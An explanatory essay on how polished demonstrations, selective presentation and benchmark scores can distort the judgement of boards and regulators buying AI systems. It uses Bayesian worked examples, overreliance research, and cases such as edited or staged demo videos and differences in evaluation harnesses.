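# How persuasive presentation of AI capabilities distorts the judgement of non-expert decision makers

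## When does a presentation distort a decision about AI?

Boards, ministries and regulators often have to decide whether to buy, fund or permit artificial intelligence (AI) systems that none of their members can test. Here, a decision maker is someone who has the authority to make that choice but lacks the expertise to check the system. Decision makers rely on what others show them: a score, an explanation, a confident answer, or a demonstration (demo), which is a live or recorded showing of the system on tasks the presenter chose. Psychologists, economists and philosophers studied how such displays sway judgement long before the current generation of AI.

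For example, a ministry that pays housing benefit might want software to select claims for fraud checks. The supplier has an hour with the approval board. The presenter runs six claims through the system, which flags two and gives a fluent paragraph of reasons for each. A slide shows a high accuracy figure. Members ask questions, the presenter answers without notes, and the chair calls a vote. Everything in the presentation may have been true, and most members leave feeling they know something about the software, but it is unclear how much they have learned.

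### Three judgements in one vote

The vote treats three separate judgements as one. The first is whether a single answer, the system's flag on the fourth claim, was right. The second is how often the system will be right on next year's claims, which no presenter will have picked. The third is whether to buy it at this price, for this use, with these clerks left to deal with the mistakes.

A good answer to one of these questions doesn't guarantee a good answer to another. A system that is right four times in five will get six out of six claims right about a quarter of the time, even if nobody hand-picks the claims. A reliable system is a poor buy if the clerks already catch nearly everything it would catch. An unreliable one may be worth having where its errors do little harm and somebody checks every flag.

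Researchers have established terms for misjudging a single AI answer. Overreliance is following an AI system's advice when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting the advice when it is right. Both terms describe behaviour, whereas trust is a state of mind. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that trust only partly governs what people do, because they also rely on a system to save time or lighten their workload. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, mention people who distrust a system but have to use it anyway. Board members may be in the opposite position, trusting the fraud software completely but never relying on it to assess a claim, because their clerks will do that.

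To measure the two errors, experimenters usually ask participants for an answer, show them the AI's advice, and then ask for a final answer. Twenty of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed worked this way. Participants overrely when they abandon a right answer for wrong advice, and underrely when they keep a wrong answer despite right advice. If the participant and the system initially agree, the final answer can't show whether the advice had any influence. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) builds this limit into its measures. Similarly, if a board didn't record its opinion before a presentation, its decision alone can't show whether the presentation influenced it. Researchers also disagree about how to count cases where the person and the system independently make the same mistake. Ten of the reviewed studies count these cases as overreliance and ten leave them out, so overreliance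 rates from different papers may not be comparable.

Judging a whole system is a matter of degree, and calibration is the match between how confident someone is and how often they are right. If a well-calibrated board is 80% sure that each of fifty systems will work, about forty of them should. A single vote is not enough to show whether a board is well calibrated.

### What a cue is worth

Presentation cues are features of how something is presented, such as polish, jargon, length and confidence, that can sway judgement whether or not they indicate reliability. For example, Sun (2026) notes in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that an explanation of a model's output may be readable and persuasive and still misrepresent how the model reached that output.

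A cue is evidence that a system is good only to the extent that good systems are more likely than poor ones to produce it. This is an instance of what philosophers call the law of likelihood. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood*, evidence supports one hypothesis over a rival if and only if it is more probable under the first than under the second, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly. How probable the cue is in itself does not matter. Even if nearly every good system gives a smooth demo, a decision maker cannot tell how much the demo should count without knowing how many poor systems give one too.

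Some invented numbers show the size of the effect. Suppose 40% of the tools that reach the board are adequate. Adequate tools give a polished demo 95% of the time and inadequate ones 80% of the time. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds before the demo by the likelihood ratio:

(0.40 / 0.60) × (0.95 / 0.80) = 0.67 × 1.19 = 0.79

Odds of 0.79 to 1 are a probability of about 44%, and counting gives the same answer. In a group of 100 tools, 38 of the 40 adequate tools give a polished demo, and so do 48 of the 60 inadequate ones, so 38 of the 86 polished demos come from adequate tools. An impressive hour-long presentation should therefore raise the board's estimate that the tool is adequate by only about four percentage points, from 40% to 44%.

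A viewer who believes an adequate tool is ten times as likely as an inadequate one to produce the polished demo multiplies the same starting odds by ten and ends at about 87%. The distortion is the difference between 87% and 44%. A clumsy demo provides more information here than a polished one. Only 2 adequate tools and 12 inadequate ones give clumsy demos, so seeing one should lower the board's estimate that the tool is adequate from 40% to 14%.

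The distortion changes the board's decision only if it moves the board's estimate across the threshold for approval. Suppose a wrongful approval does four times as much harm as a wrongful rejection. The board should then approve only if the chance that approval is right exceeds 80%, and the misreading turns a clear rejection into an approval. For an inexpensive trial that the ministry can cancel, a 30% chance might be enough, and the board would approve with or without the misreading.

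One objection is that a board has to guess the 95% and 80% figures, and two members may guess differently. Another is that classical statisticians in the line of Fisher, Neyman and Pearson reject the law of likelihood as an account of evidence. The demo is still a poor test despite both objections. A classical statistician would ask how often a test passes things that ought to fail, and would also fault a test that four in five inadequate tools pass. The exercise is useful because it makes the board ask how often poor systems would pass.

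People tend not to ask for the comparison they need to interpret a figure. *On people's understanding of the diagnostic implications of probabilistic data* (Doherty, Chadwick and colleagues, 1996) describes a 1982 experiment in which Doherty and a colleague gave 65 advanced medical students a patient with a fever and a rash who had one of two equally common, fictitious diseases. The students learned that 84% of people with disease A get the rash, and could then uncover one more figure. To work out what the rash meant, they needed the rate of rash among people with disease B, but only 11 of the 65 chose it on both of two such problems. Most looked up something else and made a diagnosis anyway. Psychologists call this pseudodiagnosticity. In other experiments the paper reviews, people picked informative questions when they could see the figures for both hypotheses side by side. A sales presentation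 normally shows only how the product performs and leaves the audience to think of the comparison.

Part of the problem is that people tend to overreact to weak evidence of any kind. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) gave 500 people signals of 16 different strengths about which of two equally likely states was true. Participants overreacted to signals that should have moved them from 50% to somewhere below 60%, and treated the very weakest signals as about twice as strong as they were. They underreacted to signals that should have moved them to 67% or beyond. The invented demo should move a viewer who starts at 50% to about 54%, well inside the range where people overreact.

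That does not get anyone to 87%, though. The three economists fitted a curve to their data. If the same curve applied to the invented demo, people would treat a ratio of 1.19 as about 1.26, and the typical participant would end near 46% instead of 44%. Misreading by a factor of eight or more needs a further cause, such as a cue that viewers take for a direct sign of quality. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that the fluent, confident text of large language models is such a cue and can lead users to mistake stylistic polish for reliability.

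A presentation may also distort a decision by leading the board to count the same evidence more than once. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) shows that, for a layperson choosing between rival experts, a second expert's agreement adds weight only if that expert is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. A disciple who would agree either way adds nothing. The same reasoning applies to presentation cues. Four independent cues, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.19, would together raise the board's confidence from 40% to 57%. But if smooth slides, quick answers, a tidy interface and a confident manner all come from one rehearsal budget, they count as a single cue and the right figure is 44%. The figure stays at 44% even if three colleagues watched the same demo and liked it.

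Goldman also considered quick, fluent replies. They may suggest that a speaker has thought the matter through, but they are a poor indicator because coaching produces them too. He considered track records perhaps the best evidence a novice can use. Only an astronomer can predict today that an eclipse will occur in a given town in 2130, but anyone there on the day can check the prediction. A supplier's forecasts about past installations can become checkable in the same way, if someone kept them.

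### Influence without a lie

A presenter can shift decisions without making a false statement, even when the audience reasons perfectly. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a prosecutor and a judge who both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses what investigation to run and must report the result honestly. A prosecutor who only wants convictions does best with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60% of defendants, half of them innocent, despite knowing exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

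The judge in this story holds no mistaken belief, and knows that each conviction rests on a 50% chance of guilt. A supplier who picks the demo tasks can likewise influence a decision without distorting the decision maker's judgement. Suppose a board starts with a 40% belief that a tool is adequate and approves at 50%. The same design would win approval 80% of the time, by passing every adequate tool and two-thirds of the inadequate ones. The invented demo passes four-fifths of the inadequate tools, so a board that reasoned like the judge would see a pass, put the chance that the tool is adequate at only 44%, and decline. A demo that easy would win approval only from viewers who overestimate what a pass shows.

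The other way to mislead without saying anything false is to leave out unfavourable information. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had participants play a game in which senders could disclose or withhold private information. Senders disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it was not. Many receivers were not suspicious enough when information was withheld, at least when they did not get repeated feedback. A ministry that buys one fraud-detection system in a decade gets very little feedback of this kind.

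Distortion can also lead a board to wrongly reject a tool. Suppose that, for half of all adequate tools and half of all inadequate ones, the engineer who built the tool gives a plain, halting presentation. Such a presentation is then no evidence either way, and the board should keep its estimate that the tool is adequate at 40%. Members who think such a presentation is five times as likely for an inadequate tool lower their estimate to about 12% and reject a tool they might otherwise have tried.

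Underreaction to strong evidence has a similar effect. A proper trial on the ministry's own claims might give a good result that really is ten times likelier if the tool is adequate than if it isn't. The board should then be 87% confident that the tool is adequate and approve it, since its threshold is 80%. On the curve from Augenblick and colleagues, the board would reach only about 78% confidence and reject the tool.

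### Which evidence counts for most

Four kinds of study can provide evidence on whether presentation distorts the judgement of real decision makers. The most informative would be field experiments, in which researchers randomly vary how an AI system is presented to office holders whose decisions have real consequences. This would isolate the effect of presentation on the relevant people under realistic pressure. A change in approvals would show that the presentation influenced them, but someone would also have to find out whether the system worked to establish that the change was an error.

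Studies of professionals come next, usually with hypothetical cases for people with relevant training to judge. The medical students are a near example, and their results are a reason not to assume that professional education solves the problem. But a doctor reading a scan and a hospital director buying the scanner's software make different judgements, so findings about one may not apply to the other.

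Most of the evidence comes from laboratory studies of lay people. These studies are good at isolating a cause because the experimenter knows which advice was wrong and changes one feature at a time. However, their participants and stakes often differ from those in real decisions about AI. Of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 used lay people or crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI system. Nearly half set tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. Almost all of them measured whether people accepted individual answers, which is quite different from deciding whether to buy an AI system.

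Laboratory results sometimes hold in other settings. Augenblick and colleagues looked for their laboratory pattern in more than five million sports-betting transactions and four million daily option prices, where real money was at stake. They found that prices moved too much when news was weak and too little when it was strong. But market prices reflect the marginal trader, and an approval board's opinions are not traded in any market, so the finding may not apply to boards.

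Documented cases are the best evidence of the consequences of a bad approval, but the weakest evidence of how often presentation misleads, because people mostly write them up when something has failed. Ibrahim and colleagues took 1,339 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and had three language models pick out those that involved overreliance. They concede that the known harms from language models are often isolated cases. Such records also include few wrongful rejections, since no incident occurs when a board turns down a useful tool.

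Failure files can also make a good sign look like a bad one. In the invented market, 48 of the 60 inadequate tools (80%) had given polished demos, so an auditor who reviewed those tools might well conclude that polish is a warning sign. The auditor would have no reason to review the 40 adequate tools, of which an even higher share, 38 (95%), had given polished demos.

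## What can a decision maker learn from a demonstration?

The board that watched six benefit claims go through the fraud software learned that the software can process a claim and give a reason for its flag, provided nobody tampered with the demonstration.

### Proof that it can be done

A successful demo shows that the system can do the task at least once under the conditions of the demo, which is enough to answer some questions. For example, one correctly read form refutes the belief that no software can read a handwritten claim form. The viewer needs no statistics or knowledge of how the program works to see this. Polish is weaker evidence because a poor system can also be presented well, but a performance that no poor system could give is conclusive, however doubtful the viewer was beforehand.

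One success can justify a purchase. Suppose some engineers want a program that finds flaws in their code, and they can check each reported flaw within a minute. A program that succeeds on 17% of attempts has an 84% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts, and the engineers can discard the failures. A regulator who worries about misuse may also need only one success, since a model that can occasionally help with an attack may already be dangerous. A failed demo proves much less than a successful one, because a better prompt or a second attempt might have worked.

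The ministry can't discard the software's failures, because its clerks can check a flag only by investigating the claimant and may never hear about the frauds that the software missed. Beyond proof that the software can succeed, the board therefore needs to know how often it is right, whether it is right on the ministry's own claims, and how much help it gets from people.

### What rehearsal does to the evidence

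Suppose the software handles a claim in five steps, from reading the form to writing out its reasons, and each step succeeds 70% of the time independently of the others. The chance of a clean run is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.168

or about 17%. A supplier who records ten rehearsals gets at least one clean run with a probability of

1 − (1 − 0.168)^10 = 0.84

The supplier can then show that recording, which is completely genuine.

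A better system, with steps that each succeed 95% of the time, runs cleanly 77% of the time and is almost certain to do so at least once in ten attempts. If the board sees a single live run, a clean result is 4.6 times as likely from the better system as from the worse one. A board that was 40% confident it was looking at the better system should then be about 75% confident. If the board sees the best of ten recordings, a clean result is only 1.19 times as likely from the better system, because the worse one has an 84% chance of producing at least one. The board's confidence should then rise only to 44%. The two clean runs may look identical on screen. The difference in confidence comes almost entirely from the number of discarded takes, which a recording doesn't show.

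These calculations assume that rehearsals are independent. Software that always gives the same output for the same input will get a given claim right in every rehearsal or in none, so its supplier has to choose which claims to show instead of which run. This is easy even if the system is right on only 60% of claims, because testing ten will yield six correct ones on average, enough to fill the presentation to the board. The presenter may not intend to deceive anyone, since few people would use a one-hour meeting to show examples they know will fail.

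### How much a clean record rules out

Now suppose the supplier gives a fair demonstration. The board fixes the number of runs in advance, draws the claims at random from its own files and sees every result. It watches five runs and sees no errors.

If the system fails on a share p of claims, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the record at 95% confidence, set this chance equal to 5% and solve for p:

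(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Five clean runs rule out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above 45%. A system that fails on 45% of claims would still produce five clean runs about one time in twenty, and a system with a higher failure rate would do so less often. This doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the true rate is below 45%, because that probability also depends on what the board believed beforehand.

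For longer records, p is roughly 3/n. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small.

| Clean runs, no failures | Highest compatible failure rate | Shortcut, 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | not usable |
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 6 | 39% | 50% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 59 | 5.0% | 5.1% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

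To rule out a failure rate above 1%, the board would have to watch the system process 299 claims without a mistake, which is more than it could watch in an hour. If the board insists on a perfect record, it may also wrongly reject a good system. A system that fails on only 1% of claims has a 45% chance of making at least one mistake in 59 claims.

The bound applies only to the kind of case that the board tested. Suppose the software is right on 98% of typed forms and 60% of handwritten ones, and half of the ministry's claims are handwritten. It will then be right on 79% of the claims overall. It will get six out of six typed forms right 89% of the time, but six out of six forms drawn from the ministry's files only 24% of the time. Buyers who cannot try a system before signing see only the supplier's cases, and they cannot use those to put a limit on how often the system will fail on their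 own.

### Edited, staged and human-run demos

In the cases discussed so far, the system really did what the audience saw, so even a selected demonstration proves that it can do the task at least once. Other methods of presentation weaken or remove that proof.

Editing can change which task the audience thinks it is watching. In December 2023 Google released a video in which its Gemini model seemed to follow a person's speech and movements in real time. According to the BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better*, Google had prompted the model with still frames and typed text. In one scene the model works out what a toy duck is made of after the person squeezes it, but Google had shown the model a photograph and then told it in writing that the duck squeaked. In another, the model appears to invent a geography game, but the user's prompt had already given it the rules and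 examples of a right and a wrong answer.

Google disclosed some of this. It mentioned in the video's description that it had sped up the responses, and it explained the method in a blog post published the same day. Google vice president Sissie Hsiao also defended the video on stage: "The video is completely real. All the prompts and the model responses are real" (Fortune, 2023). That may well be true, but the video was an existence proof only of Gemini's ability to answer typed questions about selected photographs, often with a strong hint. Someone who wanted a system to watch a live camera would have learned very little about whether Gemini could do it.

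A staged demo shows the system in conditions that the customer will not have. Tesla's 2016 video of a self-driving Model X opened with the claim that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. According to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, later testified in a lawsuit over a fatal crash that the car had followed a predetermined route with the help of 3D mapping. He said that drivers took over during test runs and that a test car hit a fence while trying to park itself. He also testified that the video did not show what a production car could do at the time.

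The Tesla video is also one of the few documented examples of selection. Companies don't usually publish their failed takes, so known cases are a poor guide to how common selection is. The New York Times reported the crash in 2021 from anonymous sources, and no Tesla employee publicly confirmed it until Elluswamy's testimony came out.

If people secretly do the work, a demonstration doesn't show that the AI can do the task even once. The shopping app Nate offered to use AI to complete purchases on any retail website. In a civil complaint against its founder, Albert Saniger, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (2025) alleges that contract workers, mainly in the Philippines, entered the orders by hand. Engineers allegedly stood by during investor demos to make sure that test purchases went through. Saniger also allegedly gave the engineers a "VIP" list of potential investors' email addresses,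 so that workers could promptly complete any orders those people placed later.

According to the SEC's complaint, an employee of one investment fund made a purchase through the app instead of just watching one. The employee then asked Saniger about the "failure rate today in terms of when a human needs to get involved", which one successful purchase cannot show. Saniger replied that automation succeeded 93% to 97% of the time, and more than 99% of the time on the sites that mattered most. The fund invested $4 million about five weeks later. The SEC alleges that people were completing virtually all orders by hand at the time.

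Trying the product did not protect the investor, because a customer's screen looks the same whether software or a person fills in the checkout form. The investor needed a record of which had done the work. The company had one, according to *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, in which the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, announced parallel criminal charges in April 2025. Prosecutors allege that Saniger restricted access to a dashboard of automation rates, saying the data was a trade secret. Saniger pleaded not guilty in December 2025 (MLex, *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges*, 2025).

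Controlling a robot remotely in a demonstration is not deceptive if the audience knows about it. In October 2026 Faraday Future showed an $89,000 humanoid robot to visitors in a New York park. IBTimes UK's *An $89K AI Robot Is Learning to Interact With Humans in NYC* (2026) reported that a person was controlling it remotely while developers collected data for future uses. Online videos are often less clear. *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026), from the commentary site Token Runner, checked ten videos from robot makers that month for any statement about autonomy, either in the video or on the maker's page. Three, all from one company, said that the robot was acting autonomously, and one was partly labelled. Five gave no indication, and the site could not check the tenth. The sample is small, and a label is only the maker's word, but viewers of the five unlabelled videos could not know whether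 a person was controlling the robot.

### What presenters think a demo is for

Many presenters would disagree that a demo is a failed attempt at measurement. Sociologists who study technology demos compare them to theatre, in which the presenter plays a user in a workplace that doesn't exist yet. The audience can take the same scene as a working program, a story about the future, a sales pitch, or all three at once.

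Designers have described their own work in similar terms. In *Demo or Die*, Wagner and Capucciati (1996) describe the demo of a networking technology they built for the software company SunSoft as primarily a marketing tool rather than a product, and credit its success to the visual design and the story. The French sociologist Claude Rosental studied how a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a Silicon Valley software firm each prepared and ran a demo. His *Formuler des promesses technologiques à l'aide de démos* (2019) treats demos as an important way of making promises about technology.

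Elluswamy defended the Tesla video on these grounds, saying it was meant to show "what was possible to build into the system". Google's spokesperson likewise said the company made the Gemini video to show the model's range and to inspire developers. Both videos make sense as promises. An investor funding research may reasonably want to see what a team hopes to build, and an engineer may know how much of a demonstration to discount.

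A decision maker choosing a system for next year needs to know what exists now, and may not know the conventions of product demonstrations. The receivers in Jin and colleagues' disclosure game were too trusting even though they knew its rules, and a minister at a product launch usually has no such knowledge.

### From one answer to the whole system

Even an honest, unedited demo covers only a few tasks, so viewers have to guess how the model would do on others. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) uses the term "human generalization function" for how people go from what they have seen a model do to what they expect of it on another question.

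They argue that because people choose where to use a model, its performance depends on which questions people give it as well as how many it can answer. They imagine two models that can both do arithmetic. The weaker one can do nothing else, and its users realise this. The stronger one can also do multivariable calculus, but it fails at single-variable calculus. Users who see it succeed assume that it can do all mathematics. If they give it equal numbers of questions on all three subjects, it will be right two-thirds of the time, while the weaker model, which is used only for arithmetic, will always be right.

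The researchers ran an online survey to find out how people generalise. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question, and could revise their estimate. The survey collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks, ranging from law and chemistry to logic puzzles.

For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, participants did not change their estimate, which is somewhat reassuring because it means people don't take every success as proof of general ability. The researchers trained a small language model on these responses to predict when people would revise. It predicted a revision 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one, so seeing a mistake may influence an audience more than seeing a success.

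People still made mistakes when they did generalise. Some who saw the model Llama-2 70B solve a problem about household saving became more confident that it would answer a basic arithmetic question correctly, but it got the question wrong. Others saw it keep track of players swapping positions in a football match and expected it to solve an almost identical problem, but it failed.

Vafa and colleagues also scored eight models on how well their answers matched the expectations people would form. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 scored best, at 0.569 on a scale from 0 to 1. When a mistake counted 99 times as much as a success, GPT-4 scored worst, at 0.379, and the small model Alpaca scored best, at 0.392. They conclude that large models can induce false confidence when mistakes are costly. But the reversal is slight and depends on predicted expectations rather than ones people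 reported for each model. GPT-4 was still ahead for a user who required 90% confidence before relying on an answer, which is stricter than the 80% the fraud-software board required before approving. The survey is better evidence that people generalise wrongly than that stronger models are worse to deploy.

### Judging AI by what people find hard

One explanation for these mistakes is that people judge AI as they would judge a person. Someone who can solve a hard equation can nearly always do simple sums, and someone who fails at simple sums probably can't solve the equation. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) tested whether people apply this reasoning to AI. It measured how hard people found 414 school mathematics problems. ChatGPT 3.5 got 82% of them right, compared with 67% for the average person, but its mistakes were unrelated to how hard the problems were for people.

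Participants still expected ChatGPT to do worse on problems that are harder for people, though their predictions of its success fell only about half as steeply as their predictions of another person's success. They also lost more confidence after ChatGPT failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one, and gained more after it solved a hard problem than after it solved an easy one. A presenter who demonstrates a difficult task may therefore lead the audience to expect success on many easier tasks that they never see the system attempt.

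Further experience did not fully correct the error. In another experiment, participants made 60 choices between a human and the AI, and saw after each one whether their pick had succeeded. The problems came in two colour-coded groups, one easy and one hard. The AI was right 66% of the time in both groups, while humans were right on 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones. Using humans for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones gives the best average, 72%. Using the AI for everything gives 66% and using humans for everything gives about 50%, so rejecting the AI altogether would have lowered accuracy far more than adopting it too widely.

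The researchers also varied how they presented the AI. For 59 participants, it had a name and typed out its answers letter by letter, as chatbots do. For the other 58, it was an anonymous "black box". In the first group, 34% chose the AI for everything and 55% found the best policy, compared with 15% and 73% in the second. The AI was equally accurate in both conditions, so the human-like presentation made decisions worse. The groups were small, but the task resembles a purchase more closely than most laboratory tasks do, because participants had to choose a policy for a whole class of work.

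Projection can also lead people to reject a good system. Dreyfuss and Raux showed about 900 current or expecting parents some real mistakes by a chatbot that gives parenting advice. All the answers they showed were equally useless, but some were less like mistakes a person would make. For example, if a parent asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat is useless but understandable, while advice on brands of baby food is bizarre. Trust fell 75% further among parents who saw the stranger mistakes. Afterwards, 39% of them chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the others. Only 1.3% went on to use it, compared with 3.3%, but those percentages represent only about six people and fifteen. Parents had rated a large majority of the chatbot's answers as highly useful, so the strange mistakes did not reflect its overall quality. A board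 that sees one absurd answer in a live demo could easily reject a good system for the same reason.

Both studies used models that are now old. Models in late 2026 answer most questions of this kind correctly, so a viewer who sees one right answer and expects another on the same subject will usually be right. The particular failures of Llama-2 and ChatGPT 3.5, and GPT-4's poor score where mistakes mattered most, should not count against current systems.

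People's expectations of AI may have changed less than the models have. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's different abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't. Stronger models can succeed at harder tasks in a demo, and in the mathematics experiment, successes at hard tasks raised expectations most. A board that watches a model draft an expert legal opinion may conclude that it can also copy claim numbers into a form without errors. That might be true of a given model, but the board would have to test it on claim numbers to find out. Vafa and colleagues think people's expectations will change as they get used to language models, and recommend repeating the survey to see whether those expectations become more accurate.

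## What do headline scores and accuracy claims leave out?

A supplier who wants to show more than six hand-picked claims can quote a score. Many scores come from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks used to score and compare AI systems. A benchmark usually contains far more tasks than a demo, and the supplier usually didn't choose them. But the people who run a benchmark also make choices, and some of these can change the score a great deal.

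### How a benchmark produces a number

A high headline score may partly reflect memory, because tasks that are on the internet may have been in the model's training data. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on an annual contest in solving abstract puzzles, reports top scores only on tasks that the organisers keep hidden. However, ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the contest, has to send some of these tasks to AI companies' servers to test their models. It requires the companies not to retain the data, but acknowledges that tasks may leak over time.

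A score also depends on how many attempts the model gets at each task and how many must succeed. Suppose a model succeeds on 70% of attempts at any task, independently each time. With one attempt per task, it scores 70%, which is the relevant score for a buyer who will use whatever comes out. If it gets three attempts and needs only one success, it scores 97%, which is relevant for a buyer who can discard failures, like the engineers looking for flaws in their code. If all three attempts must succeed, it scores 34%, which is relevant for a buyer who needs the same task done correctly every time.

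The size of a claimed improvement also depends on the starting point. Researchers had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edit the internal numbers of a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and its score on a 500-question mathematics test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) explains that the unedited model had been running in a "thinking" mode, where it repeated itself until it hit a length limit on 93% of the problems. With that mode off, which is the default, the unedited model scores between 44% and 52%. The sixfold gain was real, but anyone using the default setting would see almost no improvement.

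### One model at 70% and 100%

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of simple turn-based games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that every frontier system scored below 1% when the benchmark launched in March 2026. In November, ARC Prize listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the same model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% on the benchmark's standard setup.

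The difference comes from the harness, the software that controls a model's input, memory and access to tools. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the harness's effect on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record of play grew too long. OpenAI reran the benchmark's public games with two features from its own products, one that keeps the reasoning and one that summarises old material instead of deleting it. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

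OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but its explanation is plausible, and ARC Prize later found a similar gap in its own tests. ARC Prize also had a good reason to use a standard setup without provider-specific settings. It told reporters that this keeps comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. In September it began publishing both kinds of result.

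| Model | Standard harness | Harness adapted to the provider |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | about 80% | 97.7% |

Which model scores higher depends on the harness used. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by about ten points on the standard harness but trails it by two on the adapted one. A salesperson for either company could show a truthful chart with their own product on top.

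The more useful score depends on how the buyer will use the model. A firm that will use it inside OpenAI's products should look at the adapted score, because those products retain the model's reasoning and summarise in the same way as the adapted test. A ministry that wants to connect any of several models to its own software, and might later switch suppliers, may learn more from the standard score, unless its contractor will turn on each provider's features.

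Scores in the same column can also depend on the model's settings. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for six levels of reasoning effort, meaning how much working the model does before it acts. On the standard harness, scores ranged from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at the maximum. On the adapted harness, every level scored above 96%. ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run, so small differences between models may be partly due to luck.

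Someone who reads these scores as the share of games solved would misjudge both people and models, because the scoring rule rewards using few moves compared with a human reference player, as well as finishing. At launch the rule squared this ratio, so a model that took ten times as many moves as the reference player earned only 1% for the level. A model could therefore finish many levels and still score near zero, although OpenAI says that GPT-5.5, which scored 0.4%, could barely play. People can solve all the games, yet OpenAI estimates from the official logs that the average human tester would score 48%.

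Comparisons over time can also mix harnesses. After GPT-6 Astra's launch, people compared its 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that those scores came from different setups. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. Even on this less favourable setup, the best scores rose from under 1% to about 80% in eight months, so sceptics who dismiss the 99.9% as a trick of the harness understate the progress.

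### A score on paid work

The Remote Labor Index benchmark gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid for, in fields such as architecture and animation. Human reviewers judge whether each result is at least as good as a professional's. When researchers introduced the benchmark in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra.

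GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on a benchmark of games and about 21% on a benchmark of freelance projects, and both figures are true. The games test whether a model can learn unfamiliar rules in a small, closed world, which is useful to a research funder or regulator who wants to know how fast general abilities are improving. The freelance score is closer to what a company needs to know before it hands whole jobs to an agent.

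The agent could save a company money even though it scores 41.3% and so fails more often than it succeeds. Suppose a company pays a freelancer £1,000 per project, and its projects resemble those in the index. If it tried the agent first and hired the freelancer only for the 58.7% of projects where the agent failed, it would pay the freelancer an average of £587 per project. It would save money if running the agent and checking its work cost less than £413 per project, which may not be possible if checking takes an expert half a day. The index doesn't measure the cost of checking, because its own reviewers do it.

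### Whether a test measures what its name promises

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality it is meant to measure. A benchmark called a reasoning test has poor construct validity if models can pass it by recalling similar questions, or fail it because they format a correct answer wrongly.

In *Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), 29 expert reviewers examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About half were meant to measure abstract qualities such as reasoning or harmlessness but did not define them clearly. Only 16% used statistical tests to compare models. On a test of 500 questions, a score near 48% has a margin of error of about four points either way, so a two-point lead on a sales slide may be due to chance.

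Scores with these faults can still be useful. A test can rank models correctly even if nobody agrees on a definition of what it measures, just as an entrance exam can predict grades without a theory of intelligence. But someone has to check the test's predictions, and a buyer can rarely tell from the benchmark's name whether anyone has done so.

People can conclude more from a score than the test supports, as happened with ARC-AGI-3. The test is designed to help measure the gap between current AI and artificial general intelligence (AGI), which its makers define as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. The Next Web wrote that OpenAI had "declared the AGI era" based on the 99.9% score. ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but did not claim that the model was AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

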